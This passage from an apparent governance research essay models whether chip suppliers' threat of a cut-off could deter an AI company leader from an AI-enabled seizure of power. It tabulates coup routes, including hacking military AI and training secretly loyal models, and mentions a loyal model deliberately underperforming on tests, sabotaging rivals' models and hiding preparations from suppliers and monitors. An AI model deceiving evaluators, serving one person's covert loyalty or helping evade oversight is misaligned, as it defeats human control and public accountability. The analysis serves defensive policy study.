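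- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, and the model's were better 64% of the time. For Claude models released in 2025 the figure was 50%.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed the whole, so it must have started at 1% or less, and the statement doesn't reveal how large it is now.

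Even the fourfold figure wouldn't let a frozen company keep up with its rival. If AI quadrupled research labour and the chips for experiments stayed the same, the formula gives progress 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.71 and twice as fast at σ = 1. Either would let the company roughly triple its software efficiency in a year, which is the ordinary rate of progress, while the rival's effective compute grew twelvefold. The disagreement about σ makes little difference here, though it would make a large one at 1,000 times the labour. A rival with similar AI tools would also speed up, so only gains the rival didn't share would help the company keep pace.

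The estimate of the feedback loop supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the capabilities index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did early in 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the fourfold gain is real, each point since then has raised productivity by about 9%, well below the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration needs. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve, and their estimate is an average over a period in which it was probably already rising, so it doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

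AI agents also seem to run out of ideas faster than people do. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents quickly found cheap improvements, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run added little further speed. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed.

Uneven progress would also limit the gain. Suppose a training run has two steps that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computation, the run would still need half as much as before, so software efficiency would at most double. Human work can also be the step that AI doesn't improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI helps research: it supplies more labour per chip, and it takes over tasks that only people could do before.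 If the AI couldn't take over those tasks, a company that lost much of its staff after a seizure of control would be short of people as well as chips.

### Moving chips from customers to research

A leading company could also give research a larger part of its existing fleet. Running AI researchers on the chips that serve customers would take little preparation. Using those chips for large training runs is harder if they are spread in small groups across many sites.

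The possible gain depends on how much of the fleet serves customers. If that share is *f*, moving all of it to research multiplies the computing power for research by 1/(1 − *f*). Epoch AI estimated that experiments took most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Since experiments made up about 90% of research and development, customers must have used less than 45% of the total, and moving all of that to research would have multiplied research computing power by less than 1.8. The customers' share has probably grown since then as sales have grown. If it were two thirds, the factor would be 3.

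Against a rival growing fourfold a year, a factor of 1.8 offsets five months of the rival's growth, and a factor of 3 offsets about nine and a half. The company can make this gain only once, and the rival could do the same if it were willing to lose its own customers.

Going without customers would be expensive for a frontier company. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, and it expected to spend about $6 billion on computing power in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI. Six months without customers would cost it some $22 billion in sales, and it would still owe about $12 billion for computing power. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or more than $4 billion a month. A company with large reserves could pay such bills for a few months, but one that depended on new investment might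 not be able to, because investors would question the loss of customers.

A smaller shift would cost much less. A company could keep most of its revenue while slowing its service, offering customers a smaller model or cutting off free users. During a chip shortage, customers might not find this strange.

### How many AI workers a fleet can run

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is the computing power it sets aside for them, multiplied by its software efficiency and divided by the computing power one copy needs. The last figure is the hardest to estimate. Forethought assumed that each copy needs as much computation as a human brain, which is commonly put at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

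OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e have a combined peak of about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Chips rarely reach their peak, so suppose they run at a third of it. The whole fleet could then run about 1.1 million copies at once, and half the fleet could run about 570,000. But estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so the whole fleet could run anywhere from 11,000 to 110 million copies.

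A rough count of machines gives a similar middle figure. Half of OpenAI's fleet would fill about 106,000 servers with eight H100s each. A server usually handles many requests at once, and if each could keep ten copies working, that would make about a million copies. Ten is an assumption, and long tasks that keep a lot of text in memory would lower it.

Copies can also work all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as an employee, so a million of them would work as many hours as about four million people. If better software cut the compute needed to run a model to a third each year, the same chips would support three million copies a year later. A company with 2,000 researchers that ran a million equally able copies around the clock would have about 2,000 times as much research labour as before, more than the largest finite multiple in the table.

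No system is that capable yet, and on a frozen fleet the AI workers would have to share the chips with the experiments. If a company that split its research chips evenly between the two then gave 90% of them to the workers, it would have 1.8 times as many workers but only a fifth as much computing power for experiments as before. With equal weights on the two, research would be 40% slower at σ = 1 and about 15% slower even at Whitfill and Wu's 2.58. Chips that run AI workers on anything other than research would add nothing to software progress.

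## Does the threat of a cut-off deter a leader who could seize control?

A refusal of new chips can deter a leader only if *T*, the time from the refusal until the leader no longer needs anything from outside suppliers, is longer than *B*, the time from the refusal until the company loses its lead in computing power. *B* is the pipeline delay plus the time a rival then takes to catch up. With a twofold lead, a rival whose computing power grows fourfold a year and a pipeline of three to six months, *B* is nine to twelve months.

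Those numbers favour the leader. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated lead of only about 1.1 times Google DeepMind's computing power, which would make *B* four to seven months. A leader might also need more than a tie. If the plan required 1.5 times the rival's computing power, a leader who started with twice as much would fall below that level after five and a half to eight and a half months.

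Time spent on secret preparation doesn't count towards *T*, because suppliers have no reason to refuse until they learn of the attempt. If a leader prepared for two years and only the last week was visible, *T* would be at most a week.

### What each route to power needs

Forethought describes several routes to an AI-enabled coup, all of which assume AI that surpasses top human experts. The computing needs and durations in the table are rough illustrations, not Forethought's estimates.

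| Route | Who could take it | Computing needed | Time once visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the military's AI systems | Anyone with far better hacking tools than everyone else | 15,000 H100e for 10,000 AI hackers | Days to weeks |
| Build secret loyalty into military AI | Head of the company whose models go into the weapons | Little beyond ordinary training | Hours to days |
| Give orders to military AI that obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | Little; the weapons carry their own processors | Hours to days |
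| Use AI advice to weaken elections, courts and the legislature | Head of state | About 500,000 H100e for one AI copy to watch every 1,000 Americans | Years |
| Build a private force of drones or robots | Head of an AI company, or an official | About 1.7 million H100e for research alone | Months to years |
| Outgrow the state economically | Head of an AI company with a monopoly | Most of a fleet that keeps growing | Many years |

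The computing figures are based on about 1.5 H100e per AI worker, enough to match a human brain if the chips run at a third of their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 AI hackers would use less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If each needed a hundred times as much, the top of the usual range of estimates for the brain's computing power, they would use nearly all of it.

Hacking could produce results quickly because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a cyber-attack can seize control of weapons as well as disable them. Forethought adds that one AI project may design most of a military's autonomous systems, so many of them would share the same flaws. But hacking and secret loyalty both work only if the military has already deployed autonomous weapons on a large scale.

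Training models to be secretly loyal to the leader takes little extra effort because the company trains new models anyway. Once the weapons are in service with their own processors, the leader may need the company's data centres very little, and refusing to supply new chips would then have almost no effect.

A private force would require far more resources. Forethought cites an estimate that about 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development. The 1.1 million brain-sized copies that OpenAI's fleet could have run at the end of 2025 would work as many hours as 5 million people, or about a quarter of that workforce. The leader would still need factories, and every drone or robot would need its own processor. Forethought expects the largest AI company to have about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second by 2030, about 30 times the peak speed of OpenAI's fleet at the end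 of 2025, so research computing may no longer be an obstacle by then, but the need for factories and processors would be.

A small force of soldiers, human or robotic, may be enough to take a capital. Forethought's examples include coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana in 1981. French troops restored Gabon's president within days, but Jerry Rawlings held power for nearly two decades after the Ghanaian coup.

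### A seizure that takes weeks, a year or longer

The next table follows a leader with twice the rival's computing power. It assumes that both fleets were growing fourfold a year before the refusal and that the rival's fleet keeps growing at that rate.

| Time since the refusal | Leader's fleet relative to the rival's, three-month pipeline | Six-month pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 2.0 |
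| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 36 months | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A cut-off doesn't affect the outcome if the leader can seize control within weeks, because chips already in the pipeline will still be arriving. Even a leader with no advantage over its rival wouldn't fall behind until the pipeline ran out.

If a leader rents chips, the cloud host matters more than the chip supplier because the host can disconnect installed chips within hours. A host that acted at once could stop a three-week seizure of control, while Nvidia could not. The supplier's threat is therefore weakest in the case where people usually invoke it, against the head of a company that rents nearly all its chips.

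The threat may or may not deter a seizure that takes a year. The leader would finish with between 70% and 100% of the rival's computing power, which might be enough to hold a position but not to overpower the rival's defences. Small changes in the assumptions change the result. If the lead were 1.5 times instead of two, *B* would be about six and a half to nine and a half months, and the threat would deter the leader. If the rival's computing power grew only 2.25-fold a year, *B* would be 13 to 16 months, and the threat would fail.

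Better software could also make the one-year plan work. Forethought cites an estimate of a 40% chance that software alone will match the previous three years of progress within four months of AI taking over all AI research. The chips in the pipeline would barely have run out by then. If the estimate is right and the rival is more than four months behind, hardware parity after nine months may come too late to help it.

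The deterrence argument is strongest when seizing control would take years of building factories, robots or weapons. Two years after a cut-off, the leader would have at most a quarter of the rival's computing power, and after three years about a twentieth. Suppliers could also refuse to sell the processors those machines would need.

But the slowest routes give suppliers the least reason to refuse. Forethought notes that a company trying to outgrow the state might never need to break the law, since it could buy control of most of the country's resources. Antitrust cases often take years, and a chief executive could hide the company's size behind subsidiaries or allies. Even in the drone-army scenario, the company has already built its factories when the government moves against it, so most of the project's years don't count towards *T*.

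### Would the suppliers act?

A supplier can't refuse an order over a plot it doesn't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually uses it to consolidate power. The company's chip orders could stay the same throughout. Forethought observed in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly on tests.

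Nvidia's monitoring tools would reveal little about this, but a cloud host could learn more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that researchers' classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier would only establish that the company was training a model, which AI companies do routinely.

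Even after the attempt became public, the facts might be in dispute. The leader could claim to be acting under emergency powers or stopping someone else's coup. A supplier's lawyers would probably advise waiting for a court or a government to decide, and Huang's testimony that the government sets policy suggests that Nvidia would wait too. If suppliers took two months to decide, a leader with a twofold lead would have 11 to 14 months from the day the attempt became public.

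Some sellers would also rather keep the revenue than cut a customer off, and they can charge more if they have doubts about the customer. Washington had restricted sales to China for four years before Nvidia reportedly capped its cloud customers' Chinese business. Tom's Hardware suggests that the cap and tracking requirements may ease criticism from American lawmakers. It also cites a CNBC source who described a proposal for the Chinese developer Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would.

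A refusal to sell also makes it more profitable to evade the refusal. The value of Nvidia's older servers has tripled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) reports that the people prosecutors charged over the $2.5 billion of smuggled servers included several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro. So a decision by Nvidia's chief executive doesn't bind everyone who handles Nvidia's products.

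The suppliers would also have to act together. If Nvidia refused to sell and AMD or Broadcom kept selling, Nvidia would lose the sale and the leader would lose only some of the chips. An agreement among competitors to boycott a customer could break antitrust law, so the safest way to coordinate would be under a government order, which would help if the government opposed the leader.

### Could a government make them supply?

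A leader who controls the US government or has its support could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep industry supplying the country's defence. As of August 2026, Title I of the Act let the President require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

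GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's auditor, explains that the President can delegate to agencies the power to put priority ratings on orders to companies in the United States and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In a Hudson Institute essay, Schadlow gives the example of an arms maker whose copper suppliers must fill its order before others. A contractor can pass the rating down to its own suppliers, so an AI company with a rated defence contract could place priority orders for the chips it needed to fulfil that contract.

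The Defense Production Act covers much more than weapons. Congress has gradually widened its definition of "national defense" to include preparing for natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Past administrations have used the Act for purposes ranging from missiles to baby formula (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*). By those standards, a president who called a company's AI essential to national security would not be stretching the law very far.

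There is a precedent for forcing unwilling suppliers to serve a private company. In January 2001 President Clinton used the Act to make gas suppliers keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest energy provider, whatever their losses, according to an online encyclopaedia article also titled *Defense Production Act*. The government stopped the suppliers from cutting off a customer, which is what the deterrence argument expects Nvidia to do, although they were afraid of losing money rather than trying to stop a coup.

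Priority orders would cancel a cut-off and could also slow the leader's rivals. If the leader's orders went first during a shortage, the rivals' orders would go last. If that cut a rival's growth from fourfold to twofold a year, the leader's twofold lead would last a year even if the leader got no new chips, and the leader would be getting more.

The Act covers only companies in the United States, so an order could apply to Nvidia but could not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the Korean memory makers produce anything. Other governments might forbid those firms to supply a usurper. A president who opposed the leader could also use the Act's allocation power to send the chips elsewhere.

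A leader who took over the American state would also gain power over its domestic rivals, whose chips are mostly in American buildings. The nearest rival would then be China. The Institute for Progress estimates a 16-fold American advantage and 1.9-fold yearly growth in China. At that rate, China would need more than four years to catch up with a frozen American fleet, though it would catch up sooner if Taiwan sold it the chips withheld from the United States. Seizing the state would still change *B* from months to years, so the threat of a cut-off has to deter the leader before that point.

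### What each side can do beforehand

A supplier with early suspicions could act before it has proof. Nvidia, for example, could delay one customer's deliveries without announcing it. Suppose a company has twice its rival's computing power and both are growing fourfold a year. For the last six months before the attempt, the supplier slows the company's growth to twofold a year, and the chips left in the pipeline also reflect the slower rate. The company's lead then shrinks from 2 times to 1.4 times, and *B* falls from 9–12 months to 4.5–6 months.

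Quietly slowing deliveries is therefore more effective than openly refusing them, but it is risky. The supplier would be punishing a customer on suspicion, and might be wrong. It would also have to give its real reason or invent one, and a customer that learned the real reason might sue or buy elsewhere. A leader who was planning to seize control could take the delay as a sign that the plan had been discovered and act early.

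The leader can prepare as well, by buying more chips than the business needs. Raising the company's lead from twofold to fourfold adds six months to *B*. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, doubling the fleet would have required another 1.7 million H100e, or about $43 billion at $25,000 each, and nearly 2 gigawatts of electricity. Newer chips would cost somewhat less for the same speed.

Observers probably wouldn't recognise an extra doubling of OpenAI's fleet as a warning from the quantity alone. The fleet was already doubling every six months, so the increase would look like an optimistic forecast. Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell how much of the jump in Chinese H800 purchases before the US ban was stockpiling. A change in the kind of purchase would be a clearer sign. A company that had always rented might start buying its own machines, stocking unusual quantities of spare parts and moving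 its most important work out of other firms' buildings. Each of these steps has an innocent explanation, such as saving money, but together they would reduce every outside check at once.

Forethought mentions that a leading project could also sabotage its rivals' training runs with cyber-attacks, or even make their models secretly loyal. This would lengthen *B* without any extra chips. It would also be an open crime if anyone traced it, so it suits a leader who is already committed to seizing control.

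### Does dependence make a seizure irrational, or only hurried?

The deterrence view has a better case than the weeks-long scenario suggests, because no leader can know *T* in advance. Plans overrun, and a leader who expects to finish in a month has to consider what happens if it takes 18. To put this roughly, let *p* be the chance of success without any threat, *c* the chance that the seizure takes longer than *B*, and *q* the chance that suppliers refuse and keep refusing. If a seizure that runs past *B* without supplies always fails, the chance of success becomes

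$$p' = p\,(1 - qc)$$

Suppose a leader is choosing between a slow plan with a 40% chance of success and a fast one with a 30% chance. The slow plan has a 90% chance of taking longer than *B*, the fast plan has a 5% chance, and there is a 50% chance that suppliers refuse. If a plan fails whenever it takes longer than *B* and suppliers refuse, the threat cuts the slow plan's chance of success to 22% but the fast plan's only to 29%.

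The threat's effect depends on how much risk the leader will accept. A leader who would not act on less than a 35% chance of success now gives up, so the threat has worked. One who would accept 25% switches from the slow plan to the fast one. Both views can therefore be right, about different leaders. Suppliers deter the cautious leaders, who were perhaps not the greatest danger to begin with.

The threat would still do some good against a reckless leader, because a fast seizure is more likely to fail than a slow one. It may also delay the attempt, since a leader who has to win within months needs more capable AI before starting than one who can take years, and the delay gives others time to notice. But a fast seizure leaves courts, employees and cloud hosts less time to respond. The threat also rewards secrecy and discourages the slow political route, which the public can see and resist.

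The balance probably shifts towards speed as AI improves, because better AI shortens *T*, while *B* depends on building and shipping chips and changes much less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. A company that stays three months ahead of its rival is 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every year, but twice as capable when it doubles every three months. A cut-off would weaken this effect because the company's hardware would stop following the same path as its rival's, but only after the pipeline had emptied.

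### Arrangements that would extend the suppliers' reach

An ordinary refusal to supply chips is too slow to stop the quick routes to seizing control, so one response is to change how chips reach AI companies. Every way of doing this costs money and gives somebody more power.

If Nvidia leased chips instead of selling them, it would still own them and could demand them back if the customer broke the lease, but it would have to get past the customer's guards to take them. Leasing would help mainly when an independent firm ran the building and obeyed the owner. It would also be very expensive for Nvidia. If Nvidia leased out a quarter's output, worth $115.8 billion, over four years, it would collect about $7 billion a quarter plus interest, and it would bear the loss if the chips became obsolete.

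Nvidia already controls the use of some chips that it has sold, because it rents them back. Liberal.gr's *H Nvidia διπλασίασε τις προβλέψεις για επενδύσεις στο cloud*, relaying The Information in November 2025, reports that Nvidia had agreed to rent $26 billion of servers over six years from cloud hosts including Amazon and Google, which implies several hundred thousand GPUs. Nvidia uses most of its existing rented capacity for its own work and has largely stopped renting GPUs to business customers. If it sublet the servers to AI companies, it could cut off their access, as a cloud host can. But with that many GPUs, Nvidia is itself a large AI user, and its chief executive would be among the people who might misuse them.

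Smaller and more frequent deliveries would shorten the pipeline. With one month of chips on the way instead of three to six, *B* in the twofold example would be seven months. Customers would object that a training cluster needs thousands of chips at once, and that half-filled buildings waste money and electricity. Nvidia could also use each monthly delivery to pressure a customer, in a price dispute as easily as in a coup.

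Chips that need a permit renewed every week would cut the delay to about a week. Ansari, citing earlier work, gives 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years for them to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Governments may also be running out of time to require them, because they can do so only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips.

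Ansari proposes that the hardware should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not prevent it. That is sensible for a treaty between states that expect to go on dealing with each other, but it is a poor defence against a leader who needs only three weeks and doesn't care about being found out afterward. The signers would also hold power over lawful companies.

Requiring frontier companies to keep their chips with independent hosts could happen soonest, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta would have to separate their AI developers from their data centres, which they would fight. The rule would also strengthen the largest hosts, some of which compete with their own tenants and could evict them on a pretext.

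Lawmakers could limit hosts' abuse of the power to disconnect customers by requiring them to give notice or get a judge's approval first. Any such safeguard would delay a cut-off. A seven-day notice period would protect an honest company from a mistaken or self-interested host, but it would also give a dishonest leader a third of the time needed for a three-week seizure.
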